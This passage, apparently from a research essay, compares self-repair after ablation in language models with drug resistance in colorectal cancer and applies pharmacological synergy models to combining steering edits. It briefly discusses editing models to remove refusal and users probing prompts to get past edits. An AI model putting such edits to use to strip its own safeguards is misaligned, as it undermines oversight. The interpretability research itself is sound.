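Release is the reduction in opposition from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. Backup is the net change across all other components. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced a repair of 0.97 logits. Release supplied 0.32 of this and backup 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. With twenty or more heads ablated, backup was at least twice as large as release.

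Compensation varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and estimated what happened when each lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, did not recover 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. The smallest model's copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it could recover much more when those heads subtracted less. Its other attention heads also compensated more than those in the largest model.

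Compensation can also occur in large models. Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70% of the loss on factual prompts. The Chinchilla study removed whole layers and used a different task, so this figure is not directly comparable with the Pythia results.

### Compensation as a standing gain

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argued that self-repair does have a single explanation. In this account, later components respond to the target in proportion to its signal on every ordinary run. An ablation changes the signal, so the response changes too, without anything having to switch on. Earlier studies compared an intact model with an ablated one, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a proportional response from one that switches on.

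The test used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the stated fact. The outcome was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus the average logit of the incorrect answer's tokens. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect.

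To vary the strength of the core's signal, they used its activations on the two partner prompts. Let a be its value on the current prompt, a′ its value on the partner, m the midpoint between them, and Δ = a′ − a. They set the core to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about which statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, which fully reverses its signal.

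Any ablation that replaces the core's activation with a value v corresponds to λ = 2(m − v)/Δ on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4. Setting the neuron to zero then has opposite effects on the two statements. On the true statement, Δ is −4 and λ is −2, which is well past a full reversal. On the false statement, Δ is 4 and λ is 2, which exaggerates the original signal.

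Mean ablation gives an average λ near 0 when the two classes are balanced, but on individual pairs the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from matched prompts draws the replacement from either the same class or the opposite one, so λ is near 1 or −1, more or less at random. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such uncontrolled doses produced much of the apparent noise in self-repair. This is plausible, but they did not rerun Rushing and Nanda's experiments on general text with controlled doses.

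### Measuring a later component at a fixed dose

Lowering the core's signal reduces the verdict margin by itself, so the experiment has to separate that loss from the response of later components. Ahmad and colleagues used a nested intervention:

1. They set the core to dose λ and measured the verdict margin.
2. With the core still at that dose, they replaced a later component's activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt, where they had set the core to the same dose.
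3. They subtracted the second margin from the first to get the later component's contribution, E.

Both margins include the loss caused by editing the core, so that loss cancels out. A component with a positive E supports the correct verdict, and one with a negative E opposes it. E is a total effect because it includes the responses of later layers.

Their claim is that E changes along a straight line:

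E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it pushes harder against the verdict as the core's signal gets stronger, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is a clear example of a counterweight. For true statements, own is −0.404 and γ is −0.399. The table compares the line with the measured contributions, in logits:

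| Dose λ | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin by about 0.8 logits. At λ = 0 the formula puts this effect at −0.40, so neutralising the core recovers about 0.4 logits by weakening the neuron's effect. The formula works well for λ between −1 and 1, the core's normal range. Beyond that range the response flattens out, and by λ = −7 the formula's prediction is nearly one logit too high.

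### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to select components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The core could influence 81 of these components, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Most of the 81 therefore respond to the core, but the test considered only the slope, so it does not establish that each response is linear.

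Predicting responses at new doses is a better test of the line. The researchers fitted it at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the median error was about 9% of a component's range. But the new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have done reasonably well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, after adjusting for measurement noise, and a quadratic curve did better still. The response is smooth and close to linear, but the experiment doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves.

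Each point is also a mean over roughly 500 to 600 prompt pairs, so the average could be smooth even if a backup switched on abruptly, but at a different dose on each prompt. Ruling this out would require curves for individual prompts.

The link to the weights is stronger evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the component reads. This alignment predicted which components had the steepest slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The measure doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, and it ignores influence that passes through attention patterns. It also predicted the components' contributions in the intact model about as well as it predicted their slopes. An editor could still use it to shortlist components without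 running any ablations.

Ahmad and colleagues then returned to name completion in GPT-2 Small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could affect followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had classed five of these as backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope. One head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the copy-suppression head.

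This may still be consistent with the result from GPT-2 XL, where backup supplied more of the repair than release did. Gupta and colleagues defined backup by which components changed and did not vary the dose within a head, so the same components might respond linearly. For example, a head with own = 0.7 and γ = −0.7 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.7 logits once the core is neutral. In an ordinary ablation it would look like a backup, although it had been coupled to the core all along. At λ = 0.5 it would already contribute 0.35 logits, whereas a true switch would contribute either nothing or nearly all of the 0.7.

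### The disagreement about normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, while Rushing and Nanda suggest 30%. The results differ mostly because the two studies did and measured different things.

Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shortens the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with a value from the opposite class or an even more extreme one. This adds a new signal, which can leave the vector's length about the same or increase it. The percentages also have different denominators, since the 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect and the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later component's contribution. The check covered one such component in each of three models, with 50 prompt pairs per model.

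Ahmad and colleagues have a good argument that normalisation can't be the whole explanation. It multiplies a component's direct contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the contribution's sign, and several of their counterweights did change sign. But they say that this check does not carry over to deletion. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, which did delete heads, normalisation accounted for about 14% of the repair. Anyone using directional ablation should therefore still measure normalisation's effect, for instance by repeating the run with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value.

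### What the two accounts predict for an edit

Suppose component A adds 1 logit in favour of a behaviour, but removing A lowers the total by only 0.3. A counterweight that subtracts 0.7 only when A is present could explain this equally as well as a backup that adds 0.7 only when A is absent.

| Other component | Intact | A removed | Other removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
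| Backup | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the other component is a counterweight, removing A already removes the behaviour, so no second target is needed. Ablating the counterweight alone would more than triple the behaviour. If the other component is a backup, most of the behaviour remains after A is removed, and only removing both components eliminates it. Self-repair is 0.7 logits in both cases, so an editor can't use its size to decide which edit to make.

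The useful term in the affine formula is *own*, because it measures what a component still contributes once the target's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues identified 52 counterweights, and *own* was negative for 33 of them. These would keep opposing the verdict, so an editor trying to remove the verdict should leave them alone. For the other 19, *own* was mostly tiny, but it reached 0.30 logits for one component in Mistral, which would be worth adding to the edit.

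The accounts also differ on how compensation varies with the strength of an edit. If compensation is a standing gain, an edit at half strength already produces half the offset. An editor can measure the slope with small edits and calculate how much of a larger edit's effect will be offset, at least within the normal range of activations. Small edits can't detect a backup that appears only after removal. The behaviour may fall steadily as the edit gets stronger, then return when the backup switches on. The editor therefore has to remove the target first and then look for components that have become important, which is the idea behind conditional co-ablation.

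A standing gain would also affect steering vectors. If a component opposes a signal in proportion to the signal's strength, it should oppose an added vector in the same way, cancelling part of every dose. This prediction is untested because no measured dose exceeded λ = 1.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out components that have almost no coupling in the intact model but activate after an ablation. A network could easily contain both kinds. The evidence for either comes from factual recall, true-or-false judgements, name completion and next-token prediction on general text. None of these studies measured refusal, sycophancy, toxicity or evaluation awareness. Ahmad and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that counterweights could explain why refusal partly survives the ablation of its direction. Their experiments also scored only a single token, whereas a refusal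 spans many, so the behaviour has time to return during generation.

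## Feedback and resistance in drug treatment

Cells compensate for a blocked protein much as later layers compensate for an ablated head. Cancer researchers have traced one such response from the first hours after a dose to the drug's failure in patients. Tumours can also recover because a few of their billions of dividing cells may carry a mutation that makes them resistant to the drug. The drug kills the other cells, and the resistant ones regrow the tumour.

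Recovery through feedback that a cell already has is called adaptive resistance, and recovery through mutation and selection is called acquired resistance. A second drug can help with either. It has to block the particular route that the first drug opens up if the resistance is adaptive, or kill the cells that survive the first drug if the resistance is acquired. In the acquired case, the second drug's target matters less than whether a single mutation can make cells resistant to both drugs.

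Doctors often can't tell when resistance began. Resistance that seems to develop during treatment may come from cells that were there from the start but were too rare to detect, as Dazio, Epistolio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies*.

### How blocking BRAF reactivates its own pathway

BRAF is one link in a chain of proteins, the MAPK pathway, that makes cells grow and divide:

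growth factor → EGFR → RAS → RAF → MEK → ERK → growth

EGFR is a receptor on the cell's surface. RAF comes in several versions, including BRAF and CRAF. The V600E mutation leaves BRAF permanently switched on, so the lower part of the chain runs without any signal from above. BRAF mutations occur in up to half of melanomas and about a tenth of colorectal cancers.

Drugs that block BRAF shrink roughly 50 to 80% of melanomas with a BRAF mutation. They shrink only 5% of colorectal cancers with the mutation, according to Ahronian and Corcoran (2015) in *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer*. In the laboratory, the drug kept the MAPK pathway suppressed in melanoma cells but suppressed it only briefly in colorectal cancer cells. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* reports that ERK activity in the colorectal cells was rising again after 24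 hours. These cells were still using the MAPK pathway, although researchers had first suspected that they relied on a parallel one.

The loop works like this:

1. In an untreated tumour, mutant BRAF keeps ERK very active. ERK triggers signals that suppress the upper part of the chain, so EGFR contributes little.
2. The drug blocks mutant BRAF, and ERK activity falls.
3. With less ERK activity, the suppression weakens and EGFR activates RAS.
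4. RAS activates CRAF and normal BRAF. These join in pairs, which the drug blocks poorly, and they switch MEK and ERK back on.

Melanoma cells have much less EGFR, so removing the suppression has little effect on them. Guerrero, Albarrán and colleagues (2023), in *BRAF Inhibitors in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer and Mechanisms of Resistance*, attribute the difference to the tissue each cancer comes from. Colorectal tumours, unlike melanomas, arise from epithelial cells, which normally have a lot of EGFR.

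*ErbB-3 activation by NRG-1β sustains growth and promotes vemurafenib resistance* tested the bypass directly in two lines of BRAF-mutant colon cancer cells grown without growth factors. The BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib strongly slowed their growth, but when the researchers added EGF, which activates EGFR, the cells grew as if the drug were absent. This is equivalent to an installation test, because it shows that a signal through EGFR is enough to overcome the drug's effect. Trials that also block EGFR would test whether tumours in patients need that signal to resist the drug.

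### What a second and third drug achieved

In early trials, 12% of patients with BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer responded to a BRAF inhibitor combined with a MEK inhibitor, 13 to 26% to a BRAF inhibitor with an EGFR inhibitor, and about 40% to all three together. Ahronian and Corcoran attribute the differences to how far each combination suppressed the pathway. Biopsies taken during treatment showed that two drugs suppressed it less in colorectal tumours than one drug did in melanoma, while three drugs suppressed it to about the melanoma level. The response rate with three drugs was still lower than in melanoma, so response must depend on more than suppression of this pathway.

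Larger randomised trials followed. BEACON tested the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib with the EGFR antibody cetuximab in patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. BREAKWATER added the same pair to chemotherapy in patients whose metastatic disease had not yet been treated. KRYSTAL-10 tested the same approach on a different mutation, KRAS G12C, with the KRAS inhibitor adagrasib in place of encorafenib. KRAS is a form of RAS, and *Targeting the KRAS Oncogene for Patients with Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* describes the two strategies as similar. Each pair of figures in the table gives the experimental treatment first, and the last two columns are medians.

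| Trial | Compared with | Response | Time without progression | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Cetuximab and chemotherapy | 20% v 2% | 4.3 v 1.5 months | 9.3 v 5.9 months |
| BREAKWATER | Chemotherapy, with or without bevacizumab | 60.9% v 40.0% | 12.8 v 7.1 months | 30.3 v 15.1 months |
| KRYSTAL-10 | Chemotherapy, with or without a drug against blood-vessel growth | 47% v 16% | 7.5 v 8.1 months | 21.6 v 21.7 months |

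BEACON also had a group that received a MEK inhibitor in addition to the pair. *EGFR Signaling in Colorectal Cancer* reports a response rate of 26% for this group. The third target had looked very promising in the early trials, but median survival was 9.3 months with or without the third drug. Guerrero and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to compare the two groups formally.

The best results so far for this approach come from the BREAKWATER trial, in which median survival doubled (*Encorafenib, Cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer*, 2025). The European Commission approved the regimen in June 2026 (Pinching, *Pierre Fabre wins EC approval for Braftovi regimen in BRAFV600E‑mutant mCRC*, 2026). But these results are for the pair combined with chemotherapy. An arm with the pair alone stopped after 158 patients (*Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian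 Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*). Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues write in *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer* (2025) that nobody knows why the full regimen works better than chemotherapy. They suggest that chemotherapy and the targeted drugs may kill different groups of cells within a tumour. If so, some of the benefit is unrelated to the feedback loop.

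The KRYSTAL-10 trial is a counterexample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave adagrasib and cetuximab accelerated approval in 2024, after tumours shrank in 34% of patients in an earlier trial without a comparison group. OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) reports that in KRYSTAL-10, which was randomised, the pair shrank tumours almost three times as often as chemotherapy but did not significantly delay progression or death. The FDA removed the approval on 1 September 2026. The pair may still have a modest benefit, since 38% of patients who took it were alive after 30 months, compared with 27% on chemotherapy. KRYSTAL-10 differed from the successful trial in the mutation, the patients and the use of chemotherapy, so it is hard to say why the results differed. The lesson for editing neural networks is that a large immediate effect is weak evidence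 of a lasting one.

### How resistance returned

Ahronian and Corcoran describe three patients who responded to two-drug combinations and then relapsed. One tumour had 25 times the usual amount of the normal KRAS gene, one had many extra copies of mutant BRAF, and one had a new mutation in MEK1. All three changes switched the MAPK pathway back on. In laboratory models, an ERK inhibitor still worked against each of them because ERK comes after KRAS, BRAF and MEK1 in the pathway.

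Kopetz, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used BEACON for a much larger test in *Molecular profiling of BRAF-V600E-mutant metastatic colorectal cancer*. They compared tumour DNA in patients' blood before and after treatment, looking for changes in KRAS, NRAS (another form of RAS), MAP2K1 (the gene for MEK1) and MET, which encodes another growth-factor receptor. Among patients with none of these changes at the start, at least one had appeared by the end in 61.8% of those on the pair, 58.3% of those on three drugs and 6.8% of the comparison group. Many patients had several changes at once, mostly in small subgroups of the tumour's cells.

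The comparison group had also received cetuximab. But mutant BRAF signals without input from EGFR, so blocking EGFR alone has little effect on these tumours, and a new KRAS mutation would have given their cells little advantage. These patients' disease also progressed sooner, which left less time for changes to appear.

Adding the MEK inhibitor largely blocked one route to resistance. New MAP2K1 mutations appeared in 16.1% of patients on two drugs but only 3.7% of those on three. KRAS mutations were almost as common with three drugs (42.5%) as with two (45.0%), so the overall rate of resistance hardly changed.

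A KRAS mutation can make both drugs in the pair ineffective. It activates the chain below EGFR, where cetuximab has no effect, through the paired RAF proteins that encorafenib blocks poorly. This is cross-resistance, in which one change defeats several treatments. It occurs here because both drugs act on a single chain, which made sense for countering feedback but left them vulnerable to the same mutation.

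Some of this resistance may be reversible. In October 2026 the European Society for Medical Oncology reported encouraging early results from three studies that gave patients the same two drugs again (*Preliminary data support encorafenib and cetuximab rechallenge in metastatic colorectal cancer*), though it isn't clear which patients should be retreated.

### Counting resistant cells before treatment

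Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, worked out how much cross-resistance matters. In their model, a tumour grows from a single cell. Cells divide at rate b = 0.14 per day and die at rate d = 0.13 per day, and each division has a chance u = 10⁻⁹ of producing any particular mutation. They based these values on data from melanoma patients and earlier studies. They assumed that 50 different mutations could each make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug.

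The key quantity is μ, the expected share of the tumour's cells that carry one particular mutation when treatment starts:

μ = (u/s) · ln(Ms)

M is the number of cells in the tumour, and s = 1 − d/b is the chance that the descendants of a single cell do not die out. Here s is about 0.071. Most new cells die, so the tumour has gone through about 14 divisions for every cell it now contains, and each division was a chance to mutate. The logarithm appears because mutants that arose early have had time to multiply.

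For a lesion of 10¹⁰ cells, ln(Ms) is about 20.4 and μ is about 2.85 × 10⁻⁷. The expected number of resistant cells depends on the treatment:

- With one drug, it is M × 50 × μ, or about 143,000.
- With two drugs and no mutation that defeats both, it is M × 50 × 50 × μ², or about 2.
- With two drugs and a single mutation that defeats both, it is roughly M × μ, or about 2,900.

Cells resistant to both drugs are extremely rare when resistance requires two separate mutations, because the expected count depends on the product of two tiny probabilities. If a single mutation can make a cell resistant to both drugs, the expected count is about 1,400 times higher.

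The average of 2 is also slightly misleading because, by the model's formulas, only about 4% of such lesions contain any doubly resistant cells, and those lesions have about 50 each on average. Some of these small groups of resistant cells die out by chance, so treatment with both drugs would fail in about 1.3% of lesions.

Bozic and colleagues then counted the metastases in 22 patients and estimated the number of cells in each. They used the model to calculate the chance that treatment would fail to eradicate every lesion. These are five of the 22:

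| Metastases | Total cells | One drug | Two drugs, one shared mutation | Two drugs, no shared mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 28.3% |
| 14 | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| 9 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 100% | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 8.5 × 10⁸ | 100% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

The model's expected number of cures among the 22 patients is about 20 if no mutation defeats both drugs and less than one if a single mutation does. A third drug doesn't help if one mutation can defeat all three.

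These are predictions, and the last column rests on generous assumptions. Patients must tolerate both drugs at effective doses. If cells divided every day instead of every week, even two drugs with no shared resistance mutation would fail in 37% of the patients. The biggest problem is finding two drugs that don't share one. Bozic and colleagues note that cells can resist many unrelated drugs by pumping them out, and that extra growth factors can protect cells against drugs with different targets. The KRAS mutations in BEACON show that a single mutation can cause resistance to both encorafenib and cetuximab.

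### Both drugs at once or one after the other

Doctors often give one targeted drug until the cancer returns and then switch to another. Bozic and colleagues compared this with giving both drugs at once in simulations of a lesion of 10⁹ cells. When no single mutation could make cells resistant to both drugs, simultaneous treatment eradicated the lesion in 99.9% of cases, and sequential treatment never did. When one mutation could, simultaneous treatment succeeded in 26.3% of cases, and sequential treatment still never did.

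Sequential treatment fails because the second drug is started only after the lesion has grown back. By then, the lesion again contains about a billion cells, nearly all of them resistant to the first drug. The second drug then has to work alone against a full-sized tumour, which almost certainly contains cells that resist it too.

An earlier switch gives a different result. In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of about a million cells and changed drugs near the point where the population was smallest. In practice, a doctor can recognise this low point only after it has passed. When the switch came after 10% regrowth, the cells still died out in more than 90% of runs, and this fell to about 80% after 150% regrowth. The outcome depended most on whether any cell resistant to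 the second drug was present at the switch.

Without cross-resistance, combinations still did better than well-timed sequences at all but the lowest dose tested. With cross-resistance, sequences could do better. In one comparison, where a shared mutation gave half as much protection as a mutation specific to one drug, the cells died out in 63% of runs with sequential treatment and 10% with the combination.

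The doses explain much of this reversal. To keep the total the same, Dabi and colleagues gave each drug in the combination at a strength of 0.4 and each drug in the sequence at 0.8, where the strength is the share of sensitive cells that the drug kills per cycle. Cells double in each cycle, and a fifth die regardless of treatment. From the model's survival formula, the population is multiplied in each cycle by:

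| Type of cell | Both drugs at 0.4 | One drug at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Cross-resistant (half protection) | 1.02 | 0.96 |

Cross-resistant cells slowly increase under the combination but slowly decline under the single stronger drug. If patients could take both drugs at 0.8, the factor for cross-resistant cells would be 0.58 and the combination would probably be the better treatment again. The result is therefore a reason not to split a fixed dose between drugs that the same cells can resist, but not a general reason to give drugs in sequence.

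### What corresponds to what in a network

Feedback in a cell most closely matches self-repair in a frozen model, one whose weights do not change. High ERK activity in the untreated tumour suppresses the route through EGFR, and the output of the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small suppresses the backup heads. In both systems, blocking the main route removes the signal that suppressed the alternative. The match is weaker where compensation comes from normalisation or from components that erase earlier output, because no alternative route takes over.

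| Drug treatment | Language model | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reactivates a blocked pathway | Self-repair after an ablation | A cell takes hours, and a network does it within one forward pass |
| Mutation and selection | Further training after an edit | Mutations are random, while training calculates how to change the weights |
| One mutation defeats several drugs | One change in training undoes several edits | Nobody has a count of such changes like the 50 mutations per drug |
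| Side effects limit the dose | Loss of coherence limits the size of an edit | An experimenter can undo a run-time edit at once |

Selection has no counterpart in a single forward pass. A tumour's cells differ, and treatment changes which of them survive. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so running an edited model many times doesn't give it more chances to become resistant. Users can still try many prompts until one gets past the edit, but this finds an existing weakness and doesn't change the model.

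The order of edits therefore usually doesn't matter in a frozen model. Adding one steering vector today and another at a different layer tomorrow gives the same result as adding both together, because the model doesn't adapt between the edits. Only the text of the conversation and the activations computed from it carry over from one token to the next, and the experimenter can delete both. Sequential drug treatment is a useful comparison only if the model trains between the two edits.

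Even then, the Bozic model would probably overestimate the benefit of combinations. It treats a cell as resistant only when it can withstand both drugs, so a cell with one of the two mutations gains nothing while both drugs are present and has to acquire the second by chance. Training, however, adjusts all the weights at once in whatever direction improves the output. If restoring one of two blocked pathways brings back part of the behaviour, training will reinforce that pathway and can then restore the other. Two edits might still take longer to undo than one, but there is no reason to expect the enormous advantage that comes from squaring μ. Relearning experiments can measure how long recovery takes.

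The most useful difference is that researchers can read and reset a network's state exactly. Biologists had to compare cell lines and measure a few proteins at a time to find the EGFR loop, and they needed biopsies to check it in patients. In a network, an experimenter can record every activation before and after an ablation, then rerun the ablated network on the same prompt with a suspected backup held at its pre-ablation value. If the behaviour disappears, the backup's response was necessary for the recovery on that prompt.

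Cross-resistance suggests choosing targets on separate pathways. Two edits on the same chain may fail together if a later component can produce the behaviour without input from either edited component, just as a KRAS mutation bypasses two drugs. Edits on separate pathways don't share that weakness, though they may share others. However, splitting a limited total dose over several targets may leave each edit too weak to suppress its own pathway.

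### Doubts about the comparison

Some people doubt that intuitions about drugs and intuitions about machine learning should inform each other at all. They point out that the body's many systems interact and tend to return to equilibrium. Doubling a dose may have much more or much less than twice the effect, and drugs taken together often interfere with each other. They expect these interactions to be large on average, whereas people used to machine learning often start by assuming that separate changes roughly add up.

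Testing drugs in pairs may also miss some dangers. For example, combining ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure with diuretics and anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause kidney failure, even though any two of these drugs are usually safe together. Doctors prescribed them for about two decades before recognising the pattern. Other reactions affect only people with particular gene variants, such as those who convert codeine into morphine so quickly that an ordinary dose is dangerous.

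Assuming that effects are additive is reasonable for gentle steering, because the assumption only needs to hold roughly for small changes. The settings of a training run, for example, can interact strongly but often don't, and researchers get useful results from simple approximations that they know are false over larger ranges. The assumption is less convincing for removing a behaviour, which usually takes a large edit and can activate backup components that small edits do not.

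Cells evolved under conditions in which keeping a signal within limits helped them survive, which would help explain why they have feedback loops. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for recovering from ablation. Self-repair still occurs in networks, but it may be less common or weaker than feedback in cells.

These doubts are a good reason not to borrow numbers from medicine. We can't use a jump in response from 5% to 20% after adding an EGFR blocker to estimate what a second edit will do to refusal. The doubts are a weaker reason not to borrow a test, because interactions in a network take little compute to measure. Ten candidate targets give 45 pairs and 120 triples. No hospital could run a trial of each combination, but someone editing a network can try them all with a modest set of prompts.

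## Calculating whether a combination does more than its parts

Many pairs of edits will do more than either edit alone, because two edits change more of the network than one. To tell whether the edits in a pair strengthen each other, an experimenter needs to predict what they would do together if neither strengthened the other. Pharmacologists have several ways to calculate this, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

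### Three reference models

Let a be the share of a behaviour that edit A removes on its own and b the share that edit B removes. Suppose A removes 40% and B removes 30%.

The highest single agent model predicts that the pair will do as well as its better half:

predicted effect = max(a, b) = 40%

A pair that beats this prediction may be worth using, but B could have contributed its usual effect without any interaction.

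Bliss independence treats the edits as two separate chances to stop the behaviour. A leaves 60% of it and B leaves 70% of what remains, so 42% survives and the pair removes 58%:

predicted effect = a + b − ab = 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.58

If the pair actually removes 55%, it beats the highest single agent by 15 points and falls 3 points short of Bliss.

Loewe additivity compares doses instead of effects. An experimenter chooses an effect, such as halving the behaviour, and finds the doses D_A and D_B at which each edit achieves it alone. If doses d_A and d_B achieve it together, then

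combination index = d_A/D_A + d_B/D_B

Suppose vector A alone halves the behaviour at dose 12 and vector B alone halves it at dose 20, while 4 of A and 8 of B together also halve it. The index is 4/12 + 8/20 = 0.73. An index of 1 means the doses simply add up, and a lower index means the pair needs smaller doses than expected. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* (Palmer, Chidley and Sorger, 2019) follows the common rule of calling a pair synergistic only if the index is below 0.5, because measurement error can easily produce smaller deviations from 1.

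### One vector counted as two

A good way to compare the models is to test them on a pair of edits that can't interact. One such pair comes from splitting the dose of a single steering vector in two. Suppose the vector's effect follows the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a maximum of 100%, half of that at dose 10, and a steepness of 2. Dose 5 then removes 20% of the behaviour and dose 10 removes 50%. The first five units are "edit A" and the next five are "edit B".

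| Model | Prediction for the pair | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single agent | 20% | 50% | Synergy |
| Bliss | 36% | 50% | Synergy |
| Loewe | 50% (index 5/10 + 5/10 = 1) | 50% | No interaction |

With a steepness of 1, dose 5 removes 33% and dose 10 still removes 50%. Bliss then predicts that two doses of 5 will remove 56%, which is more than the actual 50%, so the vector seems to work against itself. Loewe gives the right answer in both cases.

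Loewe therefore suits two steering vectors that point in similar directions at the same layer, where a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, a dose of 5 from each gives a combined vector of length 9.7, almost the same as a single dose of 10. If they are at right angles, the length is 7.1, and the two vectors may affect the model in quite different ways.

Bliss is a better starting point for edits to separate pathways when each response either shows the behaviour or doesn't. These models come from pharmacology, so applying them to networks takes some judgement. The two-component networks described earlier show what can go wrong:

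| Wiring | A alone removes | B alone removes | Bliss predicts | Both remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both needed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain sum | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

When either component alone is enough to produce the behaviour, the effect of intervening on both exceeds the Bliss prediction by the largest possible amount, so a large excess can be a sign of redundancy. But two effects that simply add also exceed the Bliss prediction, so Bliss is the wrong model for additive quantities. Components contribute nearly additively to logits, so the prediction for logits should be the sum of the two separate changes.

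### Percentages, log-odds and logits

Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of prompts. Edits A and B each lower this to 75% on their own, and together they lower it to 50%.

| Scale | Each edit alone | Predicted for both | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Share of refusals removed (Bliss) | 16.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

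The pair looks synergistic on the first two scales but exactly additive on the third, log-odds, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The odds of refusal go from 9:1 to 3:1 with one edit and to 1:1 with both, so each edit divides the odds by three and subtracts ln 3 from the log-odds. Medical statisticians often use this scale for yes-or-no outcomes. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (Msaouel, Lee and Thall, 2023) gives the usual formula, log-odds = α + βX, where X could record whether a patient received a treatment. With two treatments, the formula has one term for each, plus a third if they interact.

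The choice of scale matters less for rare behaviours. If the same two edits start from a refusal rate of 10%, each alone lowers it to 3.6% and the two together lower it to 1.2%. Bliss predicts 1.3% for the combination.

When a test depends on a choice between two tokens, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of one against the other, so an experimenter can check directly whether the changes from two edits add up to the change from making both. A single logit is less informative, because raising every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities. A refusal that takes many tokens has no single logit, and the effects of separate edits may not add on the log-odds scale. The additive log-odds prediction is still worth calculating, because a pair of edits that exceeds both this and the Bliss prediction is better evidence of redundancy than a pair that exceeds only one.

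Percentages are also misleading when very little of a behaviour is left. Palmer and colleagues score drug pairs by the logarithm of what survives:

excess over Bliss = log₁₀(1 − predicted) − log₁₀(1 − observed)

If Bliss predicts 99% removal and the pair achieves 99.9%, the difference is 0.9 percentage points. The excess is 1, meaning a tenth as much of the behaviour survives as predicted (0.1% instead of 1%).

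Small tests can't detect small interactions, whichever scale is used. In the first example, where A removed 40% and B removed 30%, suppose the behaviour occurs on every prompt before editing and each condition gets 100 independent responses. The difference between the observed result and the Bliss prediction has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, so a gap of less than 13 points could easily be chance. Running all conditions on the same prompts can reduce this error. Someone who picks the best of 45 pairs should retest it on new prompts, because its score is probably partly luck.

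### Five drugs that cure without synergy

R-CHOP, a combination of five drugs, cures many patients with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. Rituximab is an antibody that binds to a protein on the cells' surface. Cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin damage DNA, vincristine kills cells as they divide, and prednisone is a steroid. Doctors developed the combination over decades of trials in patients without knowing exactly why it worked. Palmer and colleagues tested a 50-year-old explanation that each drug works independently and that cells resistant to one are rarely resistant to another.

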